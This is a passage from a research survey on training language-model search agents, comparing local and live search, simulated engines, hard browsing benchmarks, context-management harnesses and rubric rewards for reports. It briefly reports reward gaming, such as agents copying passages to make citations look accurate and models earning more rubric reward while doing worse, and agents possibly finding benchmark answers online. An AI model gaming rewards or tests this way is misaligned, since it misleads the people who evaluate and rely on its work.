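They used 20,000 of these questions to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using E5 and the 2018 Wikipedia copy. At test time they switched to Google and gave the agent the top three snippets for each query. They tested the models on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants; BrowseComp, which consists of questions about hard-to-find facts; and the search-dependent part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has expert-level questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

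| Training questions | Model size | GAIA | BrowseComp | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions and HotpotQA | 3B | 12.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| MuSiQue | 3B | 13.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| SAGE | 3B | 18.8 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| Natural Questions and HotpotQA | 7B | 14.6 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| MuSiQue | 7B | 15.6 | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| SAGE | 7B | 24.0 | 2.6 | 7.0 |

The paper reports relative gains on GAIA of 36% and 50% over the best rival training set, although the scores in its table work out to 39% and 54%. The absolute gains are 5.3 and 8.4 points. GAIA's text-only subset has 103 questions, so the larger gain is about nine more correct answers. The BrowseComp scores are too close to zero to show a difference, and on HLE the larger model did better after training on MuSiQue than on the paper's dataset.

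These results compare training sets but include no score for either Qwen model before training, so they do not show whether search training helped on Google, or by how much. They do suggest that the advantage of training on better questions carries over to live web search. On Wikipedia-based test questions of the same type as its training data, the 7-billion-parameter SAGE agent led the MuSiQue agent by 8.5 points, almost exactly its lead on GAIA.

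*ProMMSearchAgent* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model to answer questions about images, using text search over a local copy of Wikipedia, then tested it with live Google search. The untrained model, prompted to use tools, averaged 26.0% over five benchmarks. The trained agent averaged 52.9% and scored at least 21 points higher on every benchmark.

This is the largest measured gain among these tests, but some of it may not come from better searching. Training also rewarded the agent for correct formatting, for using a tool on questions that the original model had failed in all eight attempts without tools, and for answering the other questions directly. Deciding whether to use a tool does not depend on a particular search engine, which may help explain why that skill transferred. The image search tool also stayed the same, since training and testing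 both used stored results from Google's image search.

### Training in a simulated search engine

Live search is expensive to train with. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SearchGym* that one pass through 30,000 questions, with eight rollouts each and three searches per rollout, takes about 720,000 calls to a search service and costs over $500. One way to avoid this cost is to replace the search engine with a language model that writes documents in response to each query. *ZeroSearch* (2025) trained agents this way and reported an average exact match of 40.9 over seven question sets, against 39.5 for Search-R1. But a simulator can be a poor guide to a real engine because it may return useful text for queries that would find little on the web.

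*CuSearch* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measure of this loss. Its method generates 192 rollouts at each training step and trains the model on 96 of them, giving priority to those with more searches. The preferred number of searches rises during training. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in the ZeroSearch simulator, once with this method and once with standard GRPO, and tested both agents in the simulator and on a real search service.

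| Test | Search engine | Standard GRPO (EM) | CuSearch (EM) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven sets | Simulated | 44.5 | 56.3 | 11.8 |
| Average of seven sets | Real | 40.1 | 45.2 | 5.1 |
| MuSiQue | Simulated | 32.7 | 44.9 | 12.2 |
| MuSiQue | Real | 20.6 | 22.2 | 1.6 |
| PopQA | Simulated | 48.1 | 67.9 | 19.8 |
| PopQA | Real | 55.2 | 64.6 | 9.4 |

More than half of the advantage disappeared on the real engine, and almost all of it disappeared on MuSiQue, which needs several dependent searches. Shen and colleagues accept that some of the benefit was specific to the simulator. They suggest that a simulator gives more varied results than a real engine, so each extra search is more likely to find something new. This fits their results from a separate pair of agents trained and tested on a fixed Wikipedia index, where the method's advantage was only 5.0 points.

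The remaining 5.1-point advantage is over another trained agent. Without a score for the untrained model, the experiment cannot show how much of the total benefit of training survived. The advantage is also no larger than the differences Jayadas and colleagues got by changing the random seed, although CuSearch scored higher than standard GRPO on all seven question sets.

SearchGym uses a different kind of simulation, a fictional world of about 3,600 people, places and organizations. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write an encyclopedia-style page for each one, then generated 41,000 questions about the links between them. They used a link only if at least 5 of 15 test queries retrieved the right page, so every question has an answer that the agent can find. The agent cannot answer from memory because the facts are invented. This design avoids rewarding the agent for guessing, which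 can happen when Wikipedia documents are missing.

An agent trained in this world did well on the live web. The table compares it with two versions of ASearcher, another agent built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. A question counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is right. The xbench-DeepSearch benchmark contains difficult research questions.

| Agent | Search engine in training | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch | Searches per question |
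|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher | Local index | 26.2 | 43.0 | 7.03 |
| ASearcher | Live web | 38.8 | 32.0 | 5.92 |
| SearchGym | Fictional documents | 42.7 | 49.0 | 3.71 |

Zhang and colleagues' agent leads the web-trained ASearcher by about four questions on GAIA and by a more convincing 17 points on xbench-DeepSearch. The agents differ in their training questions as well as their search engines, and Zhang and colleagues trained theirs in two stages of increasing difficulty. Without the second stage, it scored only 28.2 on GAIA, so the type of questions may explain much of its success. Even so, the experiment shows that an agent can do well on the web without seeing any real web pages during reinforcement learning.

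### Trained and untrained scores on both engines

He, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the most useful scores, in *WebSeer*, because they tested the same model on both a local Wikipedia index and the open web, before and after training. They first fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on examples in which an agent checks and revises its answers, then applied reinforcement learning. During training, the agent searched with Google but could reach only Wikipedia pages. The gains below reflect both stages of training.

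| Question sets | Search engine | Untrained (%) | WebSeer (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four in-domain sets | Local index | 72.4 | 78.9 | 6.5 |
| Four in-domain sets | Open web | 77.2 | 82.6 | 5.4 |
| Three out-of-domain sets | Local index | 49.3 | 59.1 | 9.8 |
| Three out-of-domain sets | Open web | 51.6 | 57.7 | 6.1 |

WebSeer's training helped with both search engines, though less on the open web. Moving to the web raised the untrained model's score by 4.8 points on the in-domain sets and 2.3 on the other three. WebSeer gained 3.7 points on the in-domain sets and lost 1.4 on the others. He and colleagues write that their agent "performs even better when deployed in the open web" and attribute this to a transferable search strategy, but the untrained model gained more from the move, so the improvement came from the search engine. The evidence for transfer is that WebSeer still led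 the untrained model by 5 to 6 points on the web.

WebSeer's comparison with Search-R1 on harder questions has a more serious flaw, because WebSeer searched the open web while Search-R1 used a local Wikipedia index. WebSeer scored 90.0% on SimpleQA and Search-R1 only 36.4%, but the Qwen model without WebSeer's training scored 85.7% with web search. Most of the 54-point gap must therefore come from something other than that training. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that the index was responsible, since one of their Search-R1-style agents went from 26.5% to 60.3% on SimpleQA questions when they replaced exact E5 search with Google. Over the three harder benchmarks in this comparison, WebSeer averaged about 67% and Qwen without the training 61%, so the training added about 6 points.

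### Whether training has to use the live web

Zheng and colleagues argue in *DeepResearcher* that training on the live web is "a fundamental requirement" for robust research agents. They say that training on a fixed collection assumes all the necessary information is in it. An agent trained this way never has to deal with missing or outdated facts, and has little reason to learn to filter noisy results or read pages in unfamiliar formats. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO and live search on ordinary question sets such as HotpotQA.

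Their main evidence is an improvement of up to 7.2 points over agents trained on fixed collections. Scores reprinted by He and colleagues show a gap of exactly that size on Bamboogle, where DeepResearcher reached 72.8% and R1-Searcher 65.6%. Both agents used web search in the test, so this comparison avoids the problem with WebSeer's. But the agents also differed in their training questions, reward and tools, and any of these differences could account for the gap. For example, DeepResearcher had a separate reading agent that extracted the relevant parts of web pages.

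Later results contradict the claim that agents must train on live search. ProMMSearchAgent learned text search on a local copy of Wikipedia, and when tested with Google, it scored twice as high as it had before training. In the same test setup, it also beat MMSearch-R1, an agent trained with online search, on all five benchmarks. The SearchGym agent, which was trained on invented documents, beat a web-trained agent.

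Training on live search may still help. The two ASearcher versions come closest to a direct comparison, and their results are mixed. Training on the web raised the GAIA score by 12.6 points but lowered the xbench-DeepSearch score by 11, and the average over seven standard question sets fell from 56.6 to 54.6. *Search-E1* (2026) reports a more tightly controlled experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, using the same training questions and search limits for both agents. With standard GRPO, an agent trained and tested on Wikipedia averaged 0.367 exact match on four multi-hop sets, almost the same as the 0.372 for one trained and tested on Google. Neither agent was tested on the other's search engine, so the experiment cannot show whether the Wikipedia agent would have done worse on Google.

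Most questions in these tests also have short factual answers that often appear in a search snippet, so an agent has little reason to use the skills that Zheng and colleagues consider most important, such as comparing sources that disagree. Their evidence that live training teaches those skills consists of selected examples, with no count of how often the agent used the skills before training. Their training setup also spared the agent some of the web's difficulties. The software retried failed requests and reused stored results for repeated queries, and the reading agent removed much of the irrelevant text.

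Agents can learn at least one web skill, opening pages, in a simulated environment. The SearchGym agent trained in one that had separate actions for searching and for opening a page, and on the live web it opened 0.90 pages per question. ASearcher opened only 0.07, even though it was trained on the live web. When Zhang and colleagues removed the SearchGym agent's choice of which pages to open and had the search tool return full documents automatically, its GAIA score fell from 42.7 to 35.9.

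## From multi-hop questions to long browsing tasks

With a different search engine, an agent still mostly has to find a few facts and combine them. In a long browsing task, it may need dozens of searches, often has no obvious place to start, and can fill its context (the text it can read at once) before it finds the answer. Agents trained on HotpotQA-style questions mostly fail at these tasks. The open agents that succeed were trained on new questions, which their developers designed to resemble the tests.

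### Three harder tests

BrowseComp consists of 1,266 questions with short answers. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote the questions to be hard to solve but easy to check, and confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's research agent could not answer them. A HotpotQA question usually names something the agent can search for, and the page it finds leads to the next fact. A BrowseComp question instead describes an unnamed person, place or work through several clues that each fit many candidates. The agent has to propose a candidate, test it against the other clues and start again if it fails.

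*REDSearcher* (2026), which presents a search agent of the same name, offers a rough way to compare the two kinds of question. Most multi-hop questions form a chain, in which the agent needs only the last fact to find the next. Harder questions contain loops. To find the 1990 gangster film whose director cast his own daughter as the main character's daughter, the agent needs a film, a director and an actress that all fit together. The paper estimates the work as

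N · d^(k+1)

where N is the number of steps, d is the number of candidates at each step, and k is the treewidth, a measure of how many unknowns the agent has to consider together. A chain has a treewidth of 1 and a simple loop has a treewidth of 2. With three steps and ten candidates at each, the estimate is 300 for the chain and 3,000 for the loop. The formula ignores luck, since one web page that mentions all three unknowns would end the search immediately. The paper therefore also counts how many separate documents a question requires.

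GAIA tests a broader set of skills on shorter tasks. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions that people find simple but which require some mix of reasoning, browsing, reading files and using other tools. People answered 92% correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. *AIOS* (2024) describes GAIA's three levels of difficulty: up to five steps, five to ten steps, and longer tasks that combine many tools. By October 2025, the best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 64.8% on the 165 public questions.

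The third test, DeepSearchQA, mostly asks for complete lists. One of its 900 questions asks for every country with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) scores answers by F1, which combines the share of listed items that are right with the share of right items that the agent listed. If there are five correct countries, an agent that lists four of them and one wrong one gets 80%. The agent can't tell from search results whether its list is complete, so it has to judge when to stop. In Gupta and colleagues' January 2026 results, Google's Gemini Deep Research agent had an F1 of 81.9% but gave a perfect list only 66.1% of the time.

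Long searches also produce more text than fits in a model's context. Documents in one version of BrowseComp average 5,179 words, so fifty would contain about 259,000 words. Many current agents have a context of about 256,000 tokens, and a word is often more than one token. Software can shorten the pages, but a long enough search will still fill the context.

### How far ordinary training questions go

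SAGE's Wikipedia-trained agents scored between 1% and 3% on BrowseComp with Google search. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of the agent itself by replacing the live web with about 100,000 fixed documents. It keeps 830 questions for which people verified that the collection contained the necessary evidence. The paper compares a 32-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 with models that did not have its training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with BM25 and with a stronger retriever, and the number of searches with the stronger one.

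| Agent | BM25 | Stronger retriever | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 0.9 |
| Search-R1 (32B) | 3.9 | 10.4 | 1.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4.1 | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 21.1 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 21.7 |

Search-R1 did no better than Qwen3-32B, a general model from the same family. Search-R1 started from an older Qwen model that may have scored even lower, so this comparison is not a clean measure of transfer. But a second comparison of the same two models also suggests that the benefit of training did not carry over to long browsing tasks. In *Harness-1*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured what share of the relevant documents each model returned. On HotpotQA, which was part of Search-R1's training, Search-R1 returned 45% and Qwen3-32B returned 34%. On BrowseComp-Plus, Search-R1 returned 5% and Qwen3-32B 7%.

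Stopping early seems to be much of the problem. The two gpt-oss-20b rows use the same weights and differ only in reasoning effort, yet the higher setting raised the number of searches from 2 to 24 and accuracy by 21 points. Search-R1 averaged fewer than two searches, which fits the earlier finding by Zhao and colleagues that trained agents barely search more when given a larger budget. But searching more is not enough, since gpt-oss-20b searched slightly more than GPT-5 and was right half as often.

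Most of the failures happen because the agent doesn't find the evidence. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B all the relevant documents for each question, it answered 83% of the questions correctly. Two-hop training gives an agent little practice in searching for evidence that takes dozens of attempts to find.

### How Iris writes its training questions

Developers responded by generating harder questions. One of the fullest recipes is *Iris* (Ziyuan Liu, Hengqi Liu and colleagues, September 2026), which was published along with two agents, Iris-mini (35 billion parameters) and Iris-pro (397 billion).

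The recipe treats the web as a graph, with pages as nodes and hyperlinks as edges. The software chooses an answer, finds a page about it and follows that page's links to collect a small group of connected pages. A language model then reduces these pages to a graph of people, places and works with labeled relations between them. The model uses this graph to write a question whose answer lies at the end of a path with a set minimum number of relations.

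The next step removes every name that the agent could search for directly. Suppose the answer is Britney Spears, and the draft asks which singer was born in McComb, Mississippi and has a fragrance called Curious. Searching for McComb or Curious would reveal the answer. The rewritten question might instead describe a singer from a small city in the American South who has a fragrance named after a trait of people who ask many questions. These descriptions still have to identify the right city and fragrance.

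Two filters then test the question. First, a reference model tries to answer it without any tools, and the question passes only if the model fails. This removes questions that a model can answer from memory, which would probably include the one about Spears. The same model then tries again with the graph of facts, and the question passes only if the model succeeds. This removes questions with wrong or ambiguous answers.

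A question can pass both filters and still have a shortcut. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a union leader in British Columbia. Its clues included a city's name, its airport, a nearby lake and part of a public statement, that people "want to work, not protest". A model searched for those words, and the results named the leader, Jack Munro, by the second round. The paper also describes three other shortcuts: one clue may be distinctive enough to give the answer, one page may confirm several clues, or the model may recognize the answer from memory.

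A long search does not prove that a question is hard in the intended way. Deng and colleagues ran a strong model on questions from OpenSeeker, an open training set. It averaged 50 searches on the questions it solved, but the answer first appeared after an average of only 2.5 rounds. The model spent much of the remaining time checking or searching aimlessly. Their method, FORT, chooses obscure subjects, spreads the evidence over different sources and makes exact values vague, so that 1863 might become "the second half of the nineteenth century". A search agent then attempts each draft question, and FORT revises any that the agent solves too easily.

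These changes seem to improve the training data. Deng and colleagues trained the same model on four sets of 3,000 example searches. Three sets used existing open questions and averaged 30, 65 and 100 searches per question. Agents trained on them scored 55.7%, 59.7% and 60.7% on BrowseComp. An agent trained on the fourth set, which used FORT questions and also averaged 100 searches, scored 63.9%. The 3.2-point gap between the two 100-search sets is small for a single test run, but the results suggest that longer searches and fewer shortcuts both help.

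### How Iris trains on them

Liu and colleagues begin with supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts to answer the questions with live search. They discard attempts that make too few tool calls or get stuck in loops. They detect loops by compressing the text, because repetitive text compresses unusually well. A language model then looks for poor individual steps, such as redundant searches. They keep these steps in the context but exclude them from the training loss, up to a limit of 10% of the steps in any attempt.

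The agent is next trained with reinforcement learning, also using live search. It makes several attempts at each question. A large Qwen model gives each final answer a reward of 1 or 0, and also summarizes web pages before the agent reads them. Some attempts take far longer than others, so the software pauses unfinished ones and resumes them in the next training step. The weights have changed by then, so a statistical correction accounts for the difference.

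Liu and colleagues then return to supervised fine-tuning, training the agent to imitate its own successful attempts. They select questions that it solved at least once but in no more than half of its attempts. For each question, they discard successful attempts with very few tool calls and keep the shortest of the rest. After fine-tuning, they begin another round of reinforcement learning. As the agent improves, easy questions drop out of the selection and harder ones enter.

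This alternation addresses a weakness of training on hard questions, where successes are rare and most attempts in a group earn no reward. However, the paper does not report a score after each stage or results for a version without the alternation, so its results support the recipe as a whole but do not show which parts matter.

### Why a high BrowseComp score is mostly held-in success

After this training, Iris-mini scored 82.2% on BrowseComp and Iris-pro scored 88.6%. The BrowseComp questions were not in the training set, so the scores are not just memorized answers. But the agents had practiced almost the same task in training, with indirect clues, hidden names, one short answer, live web search and a similar grading rule. Moving from model-written to human-written questions requires some generalization, but far less than moving from HotpotQA to BrowseComp.

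Much of Iris-mini's score also comes from its starting model. Liu and colleagues built Iris-mini from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B but did not publish that model's own score. Deng and colleagues, who started from the same model, measured it at 62.9%. Iris-mini's gain over the starting model is therefore probably closer to 20 points than to 80, although the two groups used different software.

The revised results for FORT-Searcher, the agent that Deng and colleagues trained, allow a direct comparison before and after training. They cover models of three sizes on BrowseComp and three other tests: xbench-DeepSearch; BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp; and WideSearch, which requires the agent to collect many items and arrange them in a table.

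| Benchmark | Gain, 4B | Gain, 9B | Gain, 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 21.2 | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 34.3 | 20.2 | 20.4 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| WideSearch | 4.6 | 5.1 | 11.8 |

The gains were largest on the two tests that most resemble the training questions. Part of this difference comes from the software, which let agents clear their context and start again on those two tests but not on the others. The WideSearch results are the best evidence here of transfer to a different kind of task, since every FORT question has a single answer and WideSearch requires many. The 35-billion-parameter model gained a substantial 11.8 points on WideSearch.

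FORT-Searcher achieved that transfer without reinforcement learning. It was trained only to imitate 40,000 successful searches by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which itself scores 79.1% on WideSearch. The smaller model may have picked up general research habits from those searches that it would not have learned from the questions alone.

Imitation can also produce high BrowseComp scores. FORT-Searcher scored 83.3%, and Iris-mini, which started from the same model but also went through several rounds of reinforcement learning, scored 82.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Du, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSeeker-v2*, trained a 30-billion-parameter agent on only 10,600 example searches, averaging 65 steps each, without reinforcement learning. It scored 46.0%, compared with 43.4% for Tongyi DeepResearch, a similar-sized Alibaba agent trained with reinforcement learning.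 An earlier version of OpenSeeker, trained on about the same number of shorter searches, had scored 29.5%.

Reinforcement learning can still add to what an agent learns by imitation. Du and colleagues list scores for WebSailor-V2, another search agent, of 24.4% after supervised fine-tuning alone and 35.3% after reinforcement learning as well. But this gain also came from training on browsing questions, so it does not show that simpler questions would have been enough.

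By September 2026, BrowseComp could do little to distinguish the best systems. In results that Liu and colleagues collected that month, Kimi-K3 scored 91.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 90.4% and Claude Fable 5 88.0%. GPT-5 had scored 54.9% in 2025. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that the questions and answers increasingly appear in papers, leaderboards and logs, where a model may find them in training or during a search. Liu and colleagues blocked the most obvious source, the Hugging Face pages that host benchmark answers, but other copies remain.

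### How context management changes the score

Published BrowseComp scores also depend on context management, the rules the agent's software follows for clearing, shortening or restarting the history when the context fills up. The simplest rule is discard-all, which deletes every earlier search and result once the history passes a set length. The agent then starts again from the original question, without what it had found but with another chance to answer.

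This rule alone raised Iris-mini's score from 64.7% to 82.2%. The table shows BrowseComp scores that Liu and colleagues collected for the same agents with and without the rule.

| Agent | Without context management | With discard-all | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSeeker-v2 (30B) | 46.0 | Not reported | – |
| REDSearcher (30B) | 42.1 | 57.4 | 15.3 |
| FORT-Searcher (30B, earlier version) | 55.9 | 72.2 | 16.3 |
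| Iris-mini (35B) | 64.7 | 82.2 | 17.5 |
| Iris-pro (397B) | 72.6 | 88.6 | 16.0 |

Ignoring the harness can reverse a comparison. REDSearcher scored 57.4% with context management, while OpenSeeker-v2 scored 46.0% without it. When neither uses it, OpenSeeker-v2 leads by almost 4 points. The gains of 15 to 18 points in the table are as large as the effects that many papers attribute to training.

The extra points from discard-all do not require a new skill. Iris's reinforcement learning did not include clearing the history, but after a reset the agent sees only a question, as it did at the start of every training attempt. The benefit comes from more searching on questions that would otherwise have ended without an answer. Adding a summary of each failed attempt raised Iris-mini's score further, to 85.9%, but required still more searching.

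Discard-all helped less on other tests than on BrowseComp. It added 5.9 points to Iris-mini's score on DeepSearchQA and 9.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, where expert knowledge matters more. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to BrowseComp searches running out of context more often. This is plausible, but they do not publish how often it happened on each test.

Context management can also change how much training appears to help. Deng and colleagues found that FORT training added between 5.3 and 18.9 points on BrowseComp without context management, depending on model size, and between 17.8 and 21.2 points with it. This may be because a trained agent searches for longer and so fills its context more often, in which case a test without context management would understate how much it had learned.

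### Moving the agent's memory into the harness

The software in Harness-1 (Jiang et al., June 2026) does much more than restart the search. It keeps working notes for a 20-billion-parameter agent built from gpt-oss-20b. The agent finds evidence for another model instead of answering the question itself, and returns at most 30 documents.

The harness stores the full text of every document the agent has found and shows the agent a shorter list without duplicates. A second list holds the documents the agent plans to return, each with one of four levels of importance. After the first successful search, the harness fills this second list with the top eight results, so the agent starts with a draft list to improve. The harness also keeps a record of past searches, checked claims and remaining space. An index shows which names and dates appear in several documents, to help the agent spot connections.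 The model still decides what to search for, which documents to keep, which claims to check and when to stop.

Jiang and colleagues first trained the model on 899 example searches by GPT-5.4 on four groups of questions: BrowseComp-Plus, synthetic web questions, patents and US company filings. They then applied reinforcement learning on 3,453 questions about company filings alone. The reward depended mainly on finding and keeping the right documents, with a bonus for using a variety of tools. Without that bonus, the agent mostly searched and neglected to sort the results. Its recall, the share of relevant documents it returned, leveled off at about 53% instead of 60%.

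Surprisingly, Harness-1's average advantage in recall over Context-1, another trained 20-billion-parameter agent, was larger on four held-out benchmarks, including HotpotQA (17.0 points), than on the four groups related to its training (7.9 points). (The paper's results table gives 8.4 instead of 7.9 because it shows a larger gain on BrowseComp-Plus than the text uses.) Jiang and colleagues argue that the agent learned general operations on the notes, such as checking a claim or removing a weak document, and that these transfer better than knowledge of a particular subject.

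But the comparison is with a different system, Context-1, so a larger gap on held-out benchmarks may just mean that Context-1 did badly on them. The results table allows several other comparisons, shown below as Harness-1's average advantage in percentage points.

| Compared with | What counts | Related benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-1 | Documents returned | 8.4 | 17.0 |
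| Best other open agent on each benchmark | Documents returned | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-20b | Documents returned | 51.0 | 42.6 |
| Context-1 | Documents found at any point | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-20b | Documents found at any point | 36.1 | 7.3 |

The larger held-out advantage appears only in the first row. On LongSealQA, a held-out test with many distracting documents, Context-1 found 86% of the relevant documents at some point but returned only 56%. Harness-1 found 94% and returned 89%, so most of its 33-point advantage came from keeping the relevant documents it found. Tongyi DeepResearch returned 86% on the same test, less than 4 points behind Harness-1.

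The comparison with the untrained model comes closest to measuring transfer, and the trained model gained 42.6 points over it on held-out tests. Some of that gain may come from the change of harness, although Jiang and colleagues found that their harness alone added only about 4 points to another model's recall. Most of the rest seems to come from learning to select and return documents, since the untrained model already found many of them on these tests. That left less room to improve at finding documents, which may explain why the gain in finding them was only 7.3 points. The main results do not separate supervised fine-tuning from reinforcement learning, so either could be responsible.

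Jiang and colleagues also switched off the notes and other aids while keeping the trained weights. Recall on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions fell from about 58% to 51%, so the agent relies on its harness but keeps most of its ability without these aids. This experiment covers only a benchmark related to the training data, so it cannot show whether the notes caused the held-out gains. Testing this would require training a second agent on the same questions without the notes, then comparing both agents on the held-out benchmarks.

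## From short answers to written research reports

Even the hardest browsing questions have a name, a number or a list as the answer, which software can compare with a reference answer. Research reports can't be checked this way because two good reports on the same question may not share a single sentence. A grader has to judge whether each report covers the important points, supports them with sources and combines them sensibly.

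### What a report grader marks down

Suppose a city official asks an agent whether the city should replace its diesel buses with electric ones. An agent trained with an exact-match reward would probably search for a comparison, find a passage saying that electric buses cost less to run, and answer "Yes". In training, further searching could not have raised its reward, and adding an explanation would have lost the reward.

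A report grader would mark this answer down for leaving out the purchase price, the chargers and the loss of range in cold weather, for citing nothing, and for not mentioning where studies disagree. But an agent that found good sources on all these points and still wrote only "Yes" would get the same score. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the agent failed to gather the evidence or failed to write it up. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, classify these failures separately. The search errors include stopping early and reading only snippets, and the report errors include unsupported claims, ignored contradictions and drifting from the request.

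Most report benchmarks use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. Four of them appear in most of the comparisons below:

- ResearchQA takes many of its criteria from survey papers. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each question has about 7.5 of them.
- HealthBench covers medical conversations. It subtracts points for harmful statements, so scores can be negative.
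- *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) compares each report with one that Google's Gemini research agent wrote. A score of 50 means that the two are equally good.
- AstaBench-ScholarQA-CS2, or SQAv2, covers scientific literature. Its score is the average of four parts: rubric coverage, relevance, citation precision (whether the cited sources bear on the claims) and citation recall (whether the claims have sources that support them).

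### How a rubric becomes a reward

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an agent with 8 billion parameters directly on questions that need long answers. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 example rollouts, which included both reports and short answers. They then applied reinforcement learning with about 9,000 long-form questions and no short-answer ones. The reward works as follows:

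1. Before training, software searches for material on each question, and a language model uses the results to write an initial rubric. These criteria stay in place throughout.
2. At each training step, the agent makes eight attempts at a question with real search tools.
3. A language model compares the attempts and writes new criteria. Some reward strengths that the rubric missed, such as a relevant fact that one attempt found. Others penalize flaws, such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look accurate.
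4. Another model, the judge, gives each answer a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion.
5. After scoring, the software discards any new criterion on which all eight attempts got the same mark. It keeps at most five of the others, choosing those with the most varied marks.

The rubric score is a weighted sum of the marks:

score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

For the bus question, the rubric might give a weight of 3 to comparing lifetime costs, 2 to cold-weather range, 1 to disagreements between studies and −1 to copying passages. A report that fully compares costs, half covers range, ignores the disagreements and copies passages would score (3 + 1 + 0 − 1) / 6, or 0.5, while an answer of just "Yes" would score 0.

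GRPO then compares the eight scores. Discarding a criterion on which every attempt gets the same mark does not affect this comparison. Small extra rewards encourage correct formatting, up to three searches and citations that support their claims.

The content of the rubrics made some difference. In a 500-step experiment, Shao and colleagues started from a fine-tuned model that averaged 54.7 on the four benchmarks. Training with one general rubric for every question barely changed the average, at 54.8. Rubrics that a model wrote for each question without searching raised it to 55.6, and rubrics based on search results raised it to 56.7. In a longer experiment, updating the rubrics during training added up to 2 points.

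But a high rubric reward does not guarantee good reports. A model that skipped the fine-tuning stage earned more reward in training but did much worse on the benchmarks. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this kind of mismatch. They had experts choose between pairs of reports on over 5,000 questions, then trained a model to write rubrics that agree with those choices.

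### Short-answer agents on report benchmarks

Shao and colleagues compared DR Tulu with open agents trained mainly on short answers, including WebExplorer, which learned from long browsing questions. Their comparison also includes Qwen3-8B without further training, both with a single round of search and in DR Tulu's harness.

| Agent | Parameters | Average | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
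|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 7B | 14.9 | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 |
| ASearcher | 7B | 10.3 | 26.9 | −13.0 | 19.4 | 7.8 |
| WebExplorer | 8B | 44.4 | 42.5 | 33.7 | 64.8 | 36.7 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30B | 50.0 | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, one search | 8B | 36.5 | 40.4 | 16.5 | 56.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, DR Tulu harness | 8B | 31.9 | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 |
| DR Tulu, fine-tuned only | 8B | 53.9 | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
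| DR Tulu, full training | 8B | 65.6 | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 |

DR Tulu's gain of almost 34 points in its harness came from practicing this kind of task, so it is not evidence of transfer. Most of the short-answer agents' scores don't measure transfer either, because the comparison leaves out the models that Search-R1, ASearcher and Tongyi DeepResearch started from. WebExplorer is the exception because it started from Qwen3-8B, which the comparison includes. When Qwen3-8B had one round of search, WebExplorer beat it on all four benchmarks, by about 8 points on average. This suggests that training on short answers can help with reports, although the two models ran in different software.

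These scores depend heavily on the software used to run the model. GPT-5 met 92.3% of SQAv2's rubric with its own search tool and a prompt for a structured report, but only 74.9% in DR Tulu's harness. Shao and colleagues asked every agent for a full report. They ran WebExplorer and Tongyi DeepResearch in those agents' own software, but replaced the model that summarizes web pages with Qwen3-8B. DR Tulu also had a tool for searching scientific papers, which it used for 90% of its tool calls on SQAv2. Tongyi DeepResearch had the advantage of size, with 30 billion parameters, although it uses only about 3 billion at a time.

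*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reported a comparison less favorable to DR Tulu, using *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark with more than 2,500 expert-written criteria. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 49.5, and a version of DR Tulu from partway through its training scored 46.4. WebExplorer scored 33.4 and Search-R1 scored 0.

### Failing to search or failing to write

SQAv2's separate scores help show where the short-answer agents went wrong. The table also includes WebThinker, a 32-billion-parameter research agent with a default mode and a mode designed for reports.

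| Agent | Rubric coverage (%) | Citation precision (%) | Citation recall (%) | Words | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebThinker, default mode | 36.7 | 0 | 0 | 92 | 6.9 |
| WebThinker, report mode | 91.2 | 0 | 0 | 4,417 | 8.2 |
| WebExplorer | 78.6 | 0 | 0 | 1,250 | 9.1 |
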